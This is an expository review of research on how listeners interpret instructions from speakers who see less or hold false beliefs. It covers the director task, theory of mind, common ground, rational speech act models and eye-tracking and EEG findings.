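# Interpreting instructions from speakers with false beliefs or a limited view

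## Commands from speakers who see or know less than the listener

When a speaker sees or knows less than the listener, the listener cannot always tell from the words of a command alone what the speaker wants done. Suppose a man and a woman sit on opposite sides of a set of shelves and he tells her to "move the large cup". She can see three cups, but the largest is in a compartment that is closed on his side, so he sees only the small cup and the medium one. If she goes by her own view, she will move the largest cup, which he does not know is there, instead of the medium one he wanted.

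In 2003, the psychologists Keysar, Lin and Barr used the director task, in which people follow commands from a speaker who cannot see some of the objects they can see. Listeners make what psychologists call an egocentric error when they choose an object that fits the words from where they sit but that the speaker could not have meant. Philosophers of language and people who build AI systems have worked on other forms of the same problem, in which a listener, human or machine, has to interpret a speaker's command and carry it out.

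Speakers can fall short of what the listener knows in at least four ways:

- The speaker does not see a competing object: "Move the large cup," when a larger cup stands out of the speaker's sight.
- The speaker misdescribes the object: "Hand me the blue folder," when the only folder on the desk is green.
- The speaker is wrong about where an object is or what state it is in: "Get my keys from the drawer," when someone has moved them to a coat pocket.
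- The speaker is wrong about what the act will achieve: "Open the window to cool the room," when the air outside is hotter than the air inside.

The man with the cups has a limited view but no false belief, and his phrase is correct for everything he can see. The woman who wants her keys has a false belief, and a listener who follows her words exactly goes to the wrong place. Misdescriptions can come from a false belief, bad light or a slip of the tongue, and the philosopher Keith Donnellan made such cases famous in the 1960s. In the window example, the listener understands the words and knows which object is meant, but doing exactly as told makes the room hotter.

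### What the two of them share

In *Common Ground*, Clark (2025) defines common ground as everything that a group of people know, believe, perceive or assume, and take themselves to share. Stalnaker (2002) traced the term to lectures by the philosopher Paul Grice. People can have the same information without it being common ground. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024), Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow and then emails Barney the same thing. Both men know it, but neither knows that the other does. If she had written to them jointly, it would have been common ground between them. Information that only one person has, such as what is in their closed pocket, is not common ground. Information that only the listener has is called privileged information, and the largest cup is an example because only the listener knows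 about it.

For most commands about visible objects, one can treat common ground as what speaker and listener both know and know that they share. Strictly, though, common ground can include false beliefs. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it can be common ground between two people that Napoleon was Greek. When speaker and listener share a mistake, the listener has no reason to reinterpret the command. If both think the keys are in the drawer, the listener goes to the drawer. The problem of interpretation arises only when the listener knows that the speaker is wrong.

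One definition of common ground makes it hard to see how anyone could establish it. Each person must have the information, have the information that both have it, and so on without end. Clark counts 30 separate propositions for two people who stop after four levels, and 120 for three people, which is implausibly many for anyone to have in mind. The philosopher David Lewis's definition avoids this regress by starting from a basis, a fact that is evident to both people and shows each of them that it is evident to both. For the medium cup, the basis is the open compartment. Both people can see that it is open on both sides, so each can tell that they both see the cup. The woman can tell just as directly from the closed back that only she can see the largest cup.

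Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman (2018), in *The division of labor in communication*, distinguish three bodies of information: one's own private view, the shared view, and the partner's private view. The woman at the shelves has the easier task because nothing blocks her sight, so the man's view is just the part of hers that they share. The man knows that the closed compartments may hold something, but not what. A speaker who is aware of such a gap can guard against it by saying more. For example, a dog owner in a busy park might ask for "the little terrier with the blue collar" even when she sees only one dog.

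### Theory of mind and the false-belief task

The ability to represent what other people see, know, believe and want is called theory of mind. The classic test is the false-belief task. *Theory of Mind* (Wellman, 2024) describes a version in which children watch Jill put a toy in a drawer and leave. Someone moves the toy to a cupboard while she is away, and the children are asked where Jill will look for it when she comes back. Older children correctly say the drawer, while younger ones consistently say the cupboard. Children all over the world go from the wrong answer to the right one, typically in the preschool years, though somewhat earlier in some places.

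It seems easier to understand that someone doesn't know something than that she is wrong about it. Wellman reports that in studies of several hundred preschoolers in North America and Europe, children understood ignorance before false belief. Children in China, Japan and Singapore reached some of the earlier steps in a different order, but they too understood false belief after ignorance. The difference between a speaker with a limited view and one with a false belief therefore also appears in children's development, and a listener who can cope with the hidden cup may not be able to cope with the moved keys.

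The task also requires a prediction rather than an action, and its question draws attention to Jill's belief. A listener given a command has to notice without prompting that the speaker's belief matters, and then adjust what he does.

### Having the speaker's view wrong, and having it right without using it

Two listeners can pick up the same wrong cup for different reasons. One misjudges what the speaker can see, perhaps because she overlooks the closed back or thinks he can see over the top. The other knows what he can see but takes the largest cup anyway.

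Apperly, Samson and Humphreys (2009), in *Studies of adults can inform accounts of theory of mind development*, interpret Keysar, Lin and Barr's result as a case of adults being able to work out what a speaker sees but failing to use it when following his instructions. The adults in that experiment frequently looked at the object the speaker did not know about, and sometimes chose it, even though working out what he could see was simple and they had enough time to do it. The same pattern appeared when the speaker had a false belief about the competing object instead of being ignorant of it.

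Apperly and colleagues distinguish inferring what someone believes, holding it in mind, and using it, and they describe evidence that each takes effort. In one experiment, people watched videos of a man moving an object between boxes while a woman was present or absent. Participants told to track her belief answered questions about it as fast as questions about where the object really was. Those not told to do so were slower on questions about her belief, which suggests that they worked it out only when asked. In another experiment, people read that a man thinks the object on the table is red, and that it is really blue. They then judged pictures of the belief or of the reality more slowly and less accurately than when the two sentences concerned different objects. Holding the conflicting belief and fact in mind interfered with judgments about reality as much as with judgments about the belief.

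Two patients with brain damage show that errors about other people's beliefs can have different sources. WBA, a man with a large lesion in the right frontal lobe, scored below chance on a video version of the false-belief task because he answered from his own knowledge of where the object was. He scored above chance in a variant that kept the true location from him, so he could ascribe a false belief when he had no competing knowledge of his own. PF, a woman with damage further back on the left side, almost never made that sort of error. But when a character had seen a passport in a pizza box and had missed its replacement by scissors, PF often judged from the look of the box that the character expected pizza. After a short break she made no errors, and the researchers concluded that she had difficulty working out when and how to consider a belief. Two patients are too few to show how common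 either difficulty is, but their differences make it hard to treat all errors about other minds as one failing.

Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, uses older literature from nine fields to draw a similar distinction between overestimating what is shared and ignoring a perspective that is available. A reminder of what the speaker can see should help a listener who had it wrong, but it gives no new information to one who already knew. To tell the two errors apart, an experimenter has to ask listeners what the speaker sees, as well as count how often they choose the wrong cup.

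### The rational speech act model

Many researchers use the rational speech act model to work out how much a given word should tell a listener. Frank and Goodman introduced this probabilistic model in 2012, and *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) explains it in detail. The listener in the model interprets words by considering how a cooperative speaker would have chosen them. The model has three layers. In the notation used here, $o$ is an object, $u$ is the words, $C$ is the set of objects under consideration, and $P(o)$ is how likely the object was before anyone spoke. The sign $\propto$ means that the results are scaled to add up to one.

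A literal listener keeps the objects that the words are true of and drops the rest:

$$P_{L_0}(o \mid u, C) \propto [\![u]\!](o)\, P(o)$$

Here $[\![u]\!](o)$ is 1 if the words are true of the object and 0 if they are false. A speaker prefers words that would lead this literal listener to the right object, less whatever the words cost her in effort:

$$P_{S_1}(u \mid o, C) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\,[\log P_{L_0}(o \mid u, C) - \mathrm{cost}(u)]\big)$$

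The number $\alpha$ sets how strictly she goes for the best option. A pragmatic listener then reasons backwards from the words to the object that would have made her choose them:

$$P_{L_1}(o \mid u, C) \propto P_{S_1}(u \mid o, C)\, P(o)$$

Suppose there are three objects: a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker may say one of the words "blue", "green", "square" and "circle". Assume that the words take no effort to say, $\alpha$ is 1, and each object is equally likely at the start. The speaker says "blue".

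On hearing "blue," the literal listener assigns probability 1/2 each to the blue square and the blue circle. If the speaker wanted the blue circle, "circle" would always lead the literal listener to it and "blue" would do so only half the time, so she says "circle" with probability 2/3 and "blue" with probability 1/3. If she wanted the blue square, "blue" and "square" would work equally well, so she says each with probability 1/2. The pragmatic listener scales the two probabilities of "blue," 1/2 and 1/3, to sum to 1, which gives 0.6 for the square and 0.4 for the circle. As in ordinary conversation, the listener reasons that a speaker who wanted the circle would probably have said "circle."

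The result depends on the assumptions. With $\alpha$ at 4, the square's probability is about 0.89. With $\alpha$ at its original value, if the pragmatic listener had prior reason to think the circle more than one and a half times as likely as the square, the circle would remain more probable despite the inference from the speaker's words.

So far the speaker has seen all three objects. Now put the green square where only the listener can see it, and suppose she does not suspect that it is there. Hawkins and colleagues model a listener who fully takes the speaker's perspective by removing such an object from $C$. With the same settings as before, this gives:

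| Word | Listener assumes she sees all three | Listener removes the green square |
|---|---|---|
| "square" | blue square 0.6, green square 0.4 | blue square 1 |
| "blue" | blue square 0.6, blue circle 0.4 | blue square 0.5, blue circle 0.5 |

The row for "square" shows the same problem as the cups, because a hidden object also fits a phrase that was unambiguous to the speaker. The row for "blue" is less obvious. The green square isn't blue, but hiding it from the speaker removes the listener's reason to favour the blue square. She sees only two objects and could have singled out either by saying "square" or "circle", so her choice of "blue" doesn't favour either one. A pragmatic listener draws conclusions from what the speaker could have said but didn't. If he credits her with knowledge she lacks, he over-interprets her words, because he assumes she made a deliberate choice that she had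 no grounds for making.

The basic model assumes a speaker who knows the relevant facts, though Scontras and colleagues also describe versions for speakers with partial knowledge.

### The listener's steps

After hearing the words and taking them as a command, the listener still has four things to do, which one example can illustrate. A woman left her keys in a drawer last night. This morning, while she was out, her son's father moved them to a coat pocket. An old spare set is still in the drawer. The woman now asks her son to get her keys from the drawer.

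The son first has to establish her view, which he can do from what she was present for and what others have told her. Clark distinguishes two kinds of common ground, one from experiences two people have had together and one from belonging to the same community, such as a profession or a language. The son has plenty of the first kind. Clark argues that chatbots can establish little of it because they lack a biography, but this is less true of an assistant with a record of its earlier conversations with the same user.

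The listener next works out which object "my keys" refers to. A listener who ignored the speaker's view could open the drawer, find the spare set, and think the task was done. Given what she believes, the phrase refers to the bunch she left in the drawer last night, which is now in the coat. The rational speech act equations cover this step, with the speaker's view determining the set $C$.

The speaker's goal also matters. She presumably wants to drive somewhere, so it makes no difference where the keys were. If she were clearing out the drawer, the location would matter more than the keys. The listener can consider her goal before he has found the object, since knowing it makes some objects more likely than others from the start. This enters the equations through $P(o)$.

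Last, the listener chooses a response. He can fetch the keys from the coat, tell the speaker that they have moved, or ask which set she means. The equations only give a probability, and 0.6 for the blue square does not settle whether to reach for it or ask. The choice depends largely on how serious a mistake would be. Clark holds that people in conversation aim to understand each other well enough for their current purposes, and Abbaschian counts a difference between intended and understood meaning as a misunderstanding only if it would change what the listener does, commits to or concludes. By that standard the green folder is harmless, since there is only one folder to hand over. The command to open the window involves no misunderstanding either, because the listener knows exactly what the speaker wants done and why, but he still has to decide whether to do it.

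## The director task: how often people act on what only they can see

The director task grew out of a game that Krauss and Glucksberg described in 1977. Two people sat on opposite sides of a screen, and one of them, the director, told the other how to arrange a set of drawings. Rubio-Fernández (2016) points out in *The director task* that adults made almost no mistakes in this game, even on their first try. In the late 1990s, the psychologist Boaz Keysar and his colleagues replaced the screen with shelves, so that both people could see most of the objects but only the listener could see the rest. Adults did make mistakes in this version.

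### The hidden candle

In *Taking Perspective in Conversation*, Keysar, Barr and colleagues (2000) put a grid of 16 slots on a table between a participant and a director. The director had a photograph of the grid with its objects rearranged, and he told the participant which objects to move to make the grid match it. Panels on the director's side blocked his view of two to four slots. The same slots were closed in the photograph, so nothing in them could be part of the game. The director was a research assistant following a script, but participants thought he had been given the role by chance. They swapped roles with him for one practice round to make sure they understood what he could see.

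One grid held three candles, with the smallest hidden from the director. When he said, "Now put the small candle above it," he could only mean the smaller of the two he saw, which was the medium-sized of the three the participant saw. Another grid held three blocks in different rows, with the lowest hidden from the director, and he asked for "the bottom block".

People look around a set of shelves whatever they hear, so a look at the hidden candle proves little on its own. The researchers made a control version of each grid, replacing the hidden candle with something that did not fit the words, such as a toy monkey. Each of the 20 participants saw six grids with a hidden competitor and six control grids, while a small headband camera recorded where they looked.

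The results left open whether participants had lost track of which slots were closed. In a second experiment, with 40 new participants, the same slots stayed closed throughout and the participants helped to hide the objects themselves. The results were much the same:

| Average per critical instruction | First experiment: competitor | First experiment: control | Second experiment: competitor | Second experiment: control |
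|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks at the hidden object | 1.01 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| Total time looking at it | 420 ms | 178 ms | 452 ms | 106 ms |
| Median time to settle on the right object | 2,767 ms | 2,067 ms | 3,300 ms | 2,600 ms |
| Reached for or moved the hidden object | 23% | 0% | 20% | one reach |

In the first experiment, participants first looked at the hidden competitor an average of 584 milliseconds before they first looked at the right object. They reached for the competitor on 23% of trials, stopping themselves on 6% of trials and moving it on the other 17%. The reaches are better evidence of an egocentric error than the looks, because someone can glance at the smallest candle without thinking the director wants it.

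Participants in the second experiment seemed to prepare for the director's view. In the five seconds before the critical instruction, they looked more at the shared objects than at the hidden ones. Once they heard the instruction, they searched among both.

Keysar and colleagues concluded that listeners sometimes consider whatever fits the words from their own viewpoint, then use what they know about the speaker to correct the result. They suggest that this is a sensible way to save effort, because speakers usually fit their words to their listeners. The listener's own view therefore gives the right answer most of the time, and when it doesn't, the speaker can correct the mistake. The study's data do not show whether the speaker's view has no influence at first or only a weak one, and researchers using eye tracking have since disputed that point.

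### The object in the bag

In Keysar, Lin and Barr (2003), *Limits on theory of mind use in adults*, the participant hid an object in a bag before the instructions began, so the participant knew what it was but the director did not. The director later referred to an object they could both see, using words that fit the hidden one better. For example, she asked the participant to move "the tape" when a cassette was in view and a roll of tape was in the bag. Some participants tried to move the bag instead of the object they could both see.

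*Conversational expectations account for apparent limits on theory of mind use* (Hawkins and Goodman, 2016) gives the error rates of the 2003 study. Each participant had four chances to move the hidden object. They tried to in 30% of cases, with 71% of participants trying at least once and 46% at least twice. Nobody tried to in the control condition. The 30% and the 71% describe the same errors, counted by trial and by participant. If every participant had a 30% chance of erring on each of four trials, about three in four would err at least once. The comparable figures from 2000 are the 23% and 20% in the table above.

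In the second experiment, participants believed that the director was wrong about what was in the bag. This is a clearer test than the first, because the listener can reason from a definite belief that he knows differs from his own. A director who has no idea what the bag holds might still guess, so a listener who hears "the tape" may suspect that she has guessed right. But if she thinks the bag holds a toy car, she would ask for the car if she wanted the bag's contents, so "the tape" has to be something else.

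The experiment also tests one explanation of the earlier errors, that the director's ignorance was easy to overlook because it was only a gap in her knowledge. If so, participants should have done better when she held a definite false belief. *Why are listeners sometimes (but not always) egocentric?* (Wang, Ciranova and colleagues, 2020) points out that they did not. This is what one would expect if listeners do not consult the director's belief at all when they hear her words, because the tempting object and the right object are the same whether she is mistaken or merely ignorant.

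The wording of the instructions probably contributed to the errors. Heller, Grodner and Tanenhaus objected in 2008 that a roll of tape is a better example of "tape" than a cassette is. Hawkins and Goodman reran the study with scripted and unscripted directors and attribute some of the mistakes to the script. The objection is weaker for the 2000 candle experiment, where the phrase fitted the medium candle well from the director's viewpoint.

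### Age, attention and following a rule

Keysar, Lin and Barr describe six-year-olds as having a theory of mind much like an adult's, yet people keep improving at the director task long after that age. Dumontheil, Apperly and Blakemore (2010) compared children, adolescents and adults on a computer version in which participants either had to allow for what a director could not see or, with no director, had to follow a rule to ignore any object in a slot with a grey background. Adolescents made more errors than adults when there was a director but not when there was only the rule. Following the rule also requires people to pass over a tempting object, so a general weakness in self-control does not explain the difference well.

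In a 2004 paper, Epley, Morewedge and Keysar argued that children and adults are equally egocentric at first, but adults are better at correcting themselves. This fits the 2000 study, in which adults often looked at the wrong candle but usually moved the right one.

In *Why are there limits on theory of mind use?*, Apperly, Carroll and colleagues (2010) found that adults, too, made more errors when they interpreted instructions from the speaker's perspective than when they followed an arbitrary rule about which slots to ignore, even though the right objects were the same in both conditions. In two other experiments, switching between perspectives did not affect how often people failed to use the speaker's view. They concluded that the difficulty is in using the speaker's view, not in switching to it.

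Legg, Olivier and colleagues (2017), in *Error rate on the director's task*, asked whether the errors come from misjudging what the director sees. If so, making her view harder to judge should produce more errors. One group had opaque barriers in the grid and only had to work out whether the director could see an object. A second group had transparent red barriers, which made yellow objects look orange to the director and blue ones purple, so participants had to work out how an object looked to her. A third group saw the red barriers but no director and followed a rule.

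The researchers used two kinds of instruction. "Click on the yellow ball", with one yellow ball in the open and another behind a barrier, leaves a listener who ignores the director with an even chance of being right. "Click on the smallest blue ball", with the smallest one behind a barrier, makes that listener wrong every time. The percentages of egocentric errors were:

| Task | "The yellow ball" | "The smallest blue ball" |
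|---|---|---|
| Whether the director sees the object | 10.4 | 21.3 |
| How the object looks to the director | 3.5 | 16.5 |
| Rule, with no director | 1.6 | 4.7 |

The harder judgement did not lead to more errors. If anything there were fewer, though the differences between the two groups with a director could be chance. Most participants therefore seem to have understood the speaker's view but failed to use it. But the red barriers may have been easier to notice than the opaque ones. The researchers also dropped people who could not identify the barrier slots at the end: four from the group that judged colours, five from the rule group and none from the third. This may have made the first two groups look better than they were.

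Legg and colleagues do not rule out that listeners make extra errors with a director because someone's view is harder to keep in mind and use than a rule. They also suggest that inferring the view may use up attention that the listener needs for the instruction. Lin, Keysar and Epley studied load and working memory in 2010 and concluded that people need effortful attention to use their theory of mind. Rubio-Fernández accepts that the task depends on attention but objects to the wider conclusion, because the 2010 study tested people only on the director task. A listener short of attention might have trouble with 16 slots and a moving target without having any particular trouble reasoning about other minds.

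### The disputed difference between cultures

In 2007 Wu and Keysar gave the task to 20 Chinese and 20 American participants. They expected the Chinese participants to be less egocentric because Chinese culture stresses attention to others, and the results seemed to support this. When the grid held two blocks, one hidden from the director, the Americans looked at the hidden block more often and took longer to settle on the right one. In 2013 Wu, Keysar and two colleagues reanalysed the eye movements and found a smaller difference. Just after the instruction, both groups were equally likely to look at the hidden block, but the Chinese participants turned away from it sooner.

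Wang, Tseng and colleagues (2019), in *Perspective-taking across cultures*, tested 31 Taiwanese and 31 British students on a computer version of the task with two directors. A woman behind the grid could not see some of the objects, while a man in front of it saw everything the participant saw. Instructions were played in a female or male voice, so the correct ball for "move the large ball" depended on which director was speaking.

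When the woman spoke, Taiwanese participants chose the hidden object on 5.2% of the critical trials and British participants on 7.7%. Eye movements gave no evidence that the Taiwanese were less egocentric. They looked at the hidden competitor on 80% of trials and at an irrelevant object in the same slot on 60%, compared with 72% and 59% for the British. Both groups also showed the opposite kind of interference. When the man spoke, the woman's more limited view affected them, even though they didn't need to consider it. The researchers concluded that the two groups have the same biases.

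Both groups in the 2019 study made so few errors that a modest cultural difference in errors would be hard to detect, and its Taiwanese and British students are not the populations that Wu and Keysar compared. But the study had more participants than Wu and Keysar's, and its eye-movement results do not depend on the rare errors. Chinese listeners may correct themselves faster than American ones, but the evidence that they start out less egocentric has not held up.

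### What a worked example changes

A year later, with only one director on the screen, Wang, Ciranova and colleagues recorded errors on more than half of the critical trials. Both teams tested students at the University of Birmingham and used instructions with words such as "large" and "small". Having two directors with different views may remind listeners at every instruction that it matters who is speaking. The 2020 study also gave people less time and counted their first click, so they could not correct a wrong choice.

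The 2020 study tested which step listeners leave out. All 68 participants in its first experiment learned that the director could not see the objects in certain slots, did not know about them and could not ask for them. The experimenter then gave half of them a worked example with three torches, explaining that if the director asked for the short torch, they might be tempted to move one she couldn't see, but she must mean the middle one. The other half heard only that they would have to consider her perspective. Participants without the example made egocentric errors on 55.8% of critical trials, compared with 5.5% for those who got it.

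A second experiment, with 100 participants at Lancaster University, separated the two parts of the example:

| What the example told the listener | Egocentric errors |
|---|---|
| The hidden torch is wrong and the middle torch is right | 9.1% |
| The middle torch is right | 13.0% |
| The hidden torch is wrong | 21.0% |
| Consider her perspective | 37.7% |

Pointing out the right torch made a reliable difference. Pointing out the wrong one coincided with a drop from 37.7% to 21.0%, but participants varied so much that this could be chance. Wang and colleagues conclude that listeners know what the speaker can see but overlook how that affects the meaning of her words.

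One might object that the example simply explained the task better. The researchers reply that clear instructions should have eliminated errors once a participant had got one trial right, but participants given the example still erred on 9% of trials after that point. This reply is not very strong, since people who fully understand a task can still have lapses. The other group's results are more informative, because those participants still erred on about half of the trials after their first correct answer, so getting one trial right did not lead them to answer correctly from then on.

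The example also closely resembles the test, so a participant could learn the rule "when the most extreme object is hidden, choose the next one" and apply it without thinking much about the director. The study shows that a short prompt can remove most of the errors in this task, but not that the same people would then allow for a colleague's limited view in a conversation about something else.

### Whether attention alone can solve the task

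A listener in the director task can get every instruction right by ignoring the closed slots, without thinking about what the director knows. Rubio-Fernández therefore objects that the task does not reliably measure the use of theory of mind. Such a listener would score as an excellent perspective-taker on the usual measures, because he never looks at the hidden candle and is never slow to choose. Another listener may look at the candle because he is keeping track of what the director doesn't know, and he would score worse for it on the same measures.

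She also finds the task artificial. In ordinary life people know about many things they can't see, and listeners routinely rely on this. Participants have to suppress that assumption and treat the director as knowing only what she can see.

Her experiment reversed the usual design. It had 21 pairs of students, and the director in each pair was a real participant with no script. Each student saw a grid of four cells, one of them grey, on a separate screen. Both had learned that the grey cell was empty on the director's screen and held an object on the listener's. Halfway through, without telling either of them, Rubio-Fernández began to move the grey cell on the director's screen, so that the director now saw the object the listener thought was hidden. A director who saw an orange fish and a blue fish would naturally ask for "the orange fish". The listener, who believed the director could see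 only one fish, might wonder why the director had mentioned the colour.

Such a clue is easy to miss, because speakers often mention colours they don't need to. But 17 of the 21 listeners noticed that the director was giving too much information, and 16 suspected she could see into the grey cell. Those 16 looked at the cell less and less in the first half of the experiment, then more as their suspicion grew. The listeners who caught the change in what the director knew had paid attention to the hidden object. The four who noticed nothing said they had tried to ignore it, which was the efficient strategy.

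The evidence that the four used selective attention is thin, since it comes from what they said afterwards, and Rubio-Fernández acknowledges that their eye movements are too few to confirm it. She asked every listener whether they had suspected that the director could see into the grey cell, which could have prompted some to say yes. But all 16 who reported a suspicion could give at least one example of an instruction that had caused it, and their eye movements were consistent with their answers.

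Her argument is strongest against the eye-movement evidence, because her experiment shows that a look at a hidden object cannot by itself count as a failure to consider the speaker. The argument is weaker against cases where listeners reached for or moved the wrong object. Selective attention explains how a listener could succeed without theory of mind, but a listener who moves a candle that he hid himself has neither blocked out the slot nor used what he knows about the director. Her task can't explain such errors, because it had only four cells and nobody clicked on the wrong object.

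Both Apperly, Carroll and colleagues and Legg and colleagues found that listeners made more errors when following a speaker than when following a rule, although both required them to pass over the same objects. This counts against blaming the errors on weak attention instead of a failure to use theory of mind, since weak attention should make little difference between the two. Rubio-Fernández responds that the director in these computer versions is a picture, and she compares testing people with one to testing a tennis player against a wall. She makes the same criticism of a 2015 study by Santiesteban and colleagues, in which people did equally well with a picture of a director and a picture of a camera. They took this to mean that people do the task without thinking about minds, but she replies that neither picture had a mind to think about.

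The Taiwanese and British students did a version of the task in which they couldn't just ignore the closed slots, because the man in front of the grid might ask for something in them at any moment. None of the students mentioned a strategy for doing the task without taking anyone's perspective, and they chose the right object on more than nine in ten of the woman's critical instructions. These directors were also pictures, so the study doesn't answer the complaint about realism, but it shows that people can succeed at the task when they can't ignore what the speaker doesn't see.

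## How listeners weigh the speaker's view against their own

In the director task, listeners usually choose the right object, but they often look at one the speaker can't see before they do, and occasionally they move that one instead. Both their own view and the speaker's must therefore affect how they understand her words. Researchers disagree about when each view has its effect and how large that effect is. Much of the evidence concerns the first half-second or so after a word, because a listener who has had longer may already have corrected a first guess.

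### Four accounts of the first moments

Keysar and the psychologist Nicholas Epley hold that listeners start from their own view and then adjust towards the speaker's. Hawkins and colleagues explain that, on this account, adjusting takes effort and listeners stop once the result seems good enough, so they tend to adjust too little. If this account is right, listeners who hear "the small candle" should first look at whichever candle fits best from where they sit. The speaker's view should affect them only later, and less when they have other things to attend to.

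Barr (2008), in *Pragmatic expectations and linguistic evidence*, separates what listeners expect from how they process words. Listeners who know which objects the speaker can see expect her to mention one of them, and they look at those objects more even before she names one. Once they hear the word, its sound brings to mind every object it matches, hidden or not. Common ground therefore helps listeners anticipate but does not stop a hidden object from interfering.

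*The effects of common ground and perspective on domains of referential interpretation* (Hanna, Tanenhaus and Trueswell, 2003) and *The role of perspective in identifying domains of reference* (Heller, Grodner and Tanenhaus, 2008) give a different account, in which listeners use the speaker's view from the start as one of several kinds of evidence. Another kind, which can be strong, is how well each object fits the words. If this account is right, listeners should favour shared objects from the earliest moments but still look sometimes at a hidden object that fits the words very well.

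In 2016, Heller, Parisien and Stevenson turned this idea into a probabilistic model. In their model, the listener interprets the words from both views at once and combines the results, giving each view a weight. The model makes much the same prediction about timing, but it can also quantify how much influence each view should have.

### What eye movements show

In their first experiment, Hanna and colleagues used instructions such as "put the blue circle above the red triangle". When speaker and listener both knew about two red triangles, listeners were equally likely to look at either. When only the listener knew about one of them, listeners looked more at the shared triangle from the earliest moments and chose it faster. But they still looked at the triangle hidden from the speaker more than at a hidden object of a different kind, so their own view still influenced where they looked.

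A defender of anchoring could reply that "the red triangle" is ambiguous to the listener, and that this oddity may prompt him to think about what the speaker knows when he otherwise wouldn't. Heller and colleagues therefore tested 16 listeners with an instruction that had nothing odd about it, "pick up the big duck".

People who hear "big" tend to expect the larger of two objects of the same kind. Suppose a display holds a big duck, a small duck, a big box and a small box. If everyone can see all four, "big" could mean the big duck or the big box, and the listener has to wait for the noun. If the speaker can't see the small box, the ducks are the only pair she knows about, so a listener who takes her view into account can choose the big duck as soon as he hears "big". A listener who relies on his own view sees two pairs and still has to wait for the noun.

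When both pairs were in shared view, looks to the duck began to lag 200 to 300 milliseconds after the start of "big". When the small box was hidden from the speaker, they did not lag. The noun began about 320 milliseconds after the adjective, and people need 150 to 200 milliseconds to plan and launch an eye movement, so the speaker's view had an effect almost as early as one could be detected. After the noun, listeners looked at the hidden small box more than at an unrelated hidden object. They had evidently not ignored the box, so they are unlikely to have succeeded just by ignoring the closed slots, a strategy Rubio-Fernández suggests a listener could use.

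This is strong evidence against a strict version of anchoring, in which the speaker's view plays no part at first. But it doesn't contradict the candle experiment by Keysar and colleagues, in which the smallest candle fitted "the small candle" better than anything else on the shelves. The hidden small box was never a candidate for "the big duck", so it could only delay the listener.

The duck result is also less of a problem for Barr than for Keysar. Between "big" and "duck", the listener is still guessing what the speaker will name, and Barr grants that common ground guides such guesses. His own three experiments tested how listeners process the word as they hear it. Listeners searched for an object such as a bucket while the display also held something whose name begins with the same sounds, and Barr attributes the interference from hidden objects to limits in how people process words.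 The 2000 candle study fits his account quite well, since its participants looked more at the shared objects before the instruction but searched among both kinds once they heard it. A 2015 experiment by Mozuraitis and colleagues also fits. Listeners heard "candy" and saw a candle that looked like a lightbulb, and there was no evidence that the candle distracted them less when the speaker didn't know what it really was.

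Hanna and colleagues' result with triangles is harder for Barr to explain, because both triangles matched the words equally well and listeners still favoured the shared one. He could reply that the listeners were already looking towards the shared objects and kept looking there.

Ferguson and Breheny (2012), in *Listeners’ eyes reveal spontaneous sensitivity to others’ perspectives*, used a task without competing matching objects. Forty participants watched videos in which an actor put an object, such as an umbrella, into one of two boxes, then either moved it to the other box or put it back. On half the trials, a screen kept the speaker from seeing this second step. She then said where she thought the object was while the participant looked at the two closed boxes. When she had missed a move, listeners soon showed a weaker preference for the box that actually held the object. But they did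 not anticipate which box she would name, because their own knowledge kept interfering.

The words "the umbrella is in box A" leave no ambiguity to resolve, so word processing can't be the only source of interference. As Ferguson and Breheny acknowledge, it is still unclear whether a matching word completely overrides the speaker's view at first or is just very strong evidence.

### Putting a number on it

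In the weighting model, $w$ is the perspective weight, a number from 0 to 1 for how far the listener relies on the speaker's view. The probability that the listener takes the words $u$ to mean the object $o$ is

$$P(o \mid u) = w\,P_{\text{speaker}}(o \mid u) + (1-w)\,P_{\text{own}}(o \mid u)$$

The first term is how someone who saw only what the speaker sees would interpret the words, and the second is how the listener would interpret them from their own perspective.

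Suppose there are three candles and the speaker, who can't see the largest, asks for "the large candle". From her view the phrase refers to the medium candle with probability 1, and from the listener's view it refers to the largest with probability 1. If the listener gives her view weight $w = 0$, he takes the largest candle every time. At $w = 0.5$ the medium candle gets probability $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.5$, so the two candles are tied. At $w = 1$ he always takes the medium one.

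The listener's task is easier if there are just two identical candles, one of them hidden from the speaker, and she asks for "the candle". From his own view alone, he would now give each candle a probability of 0.5 instead of favoring the wrong one.

| Chance of choosing the right candle | $w = 0$ | $w = 0.5$ | $w = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The large candle", with a larger one hidden | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
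| "The candle", with an identical one hidden | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |

An error rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how well the hidden object fits the instruction. If listeners chose each object with the probability the formula gives, errors on 20% of trials would imply a weight of 0.8 for "the large candle" but only 0.6 for "the candle". An average weight can also hide differences between listeners, since 0.5 might mean that every listener mixes the two views, or that half use only the speaker's view and half only their own.

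Heller, Parisien and Stevenson found that a model that weights the speaker's view and the listener's own about equally explained earlier results better than one that relies on either view alone, according to Hawkins and colleagues. In *Combining Multiple Perspectives in Language Production*, Mozuraitis, Stevenson and Heller extended the model to speakers, who tailor their words imperfectly to what the listener knows.

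### Brain recordings

Brilmayer, Georgis and Schumacher (2026), in *Combined eye tracking and electroencephalography during referential selection in dyadic interaction*, tested a situation much like the one in the second row of the table. Their 26 listeners wore eye-tracking glasses and an electroencephalography (EEG) cap, which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. The shelf held two unique objects and two pairs of identical objects, with one object in each pair hidden from the director.

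The hidden twin got fewer looks than the average of the other objects the director hadn't asked for, a difference that was reliable from 1.4 seconds after the start of the noun. This surprised the researchers, and one wouldn't expect it from a listener who weighs both views equally. The visible twin got more looks than an object with no twin. When the target had a hidden twin, the EEG showed a stronger positive wave over the back of the head, peaking about half a second after the noun began. Brilmayer and colleagues interpret this wave as a sign that listeners needed more attention to pick out the target, even though they hardly looked at its twin.

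The study mainly tested whether such recordings are possible in a live exchange, and it provides little evidence about the first moments of comprehension. Hidden objects stayed in the same slots for 10 to 15 minutes while the others moved, so listeners could learn where not to look. The experimenters had also told them to keep in mind that they could see more than the director. When the researchers repeated the analysis on random subsets of participants, the results for looks held up well, but some of the EEG effects tied to the noun did not, and they call that part of the pattern suggestive.

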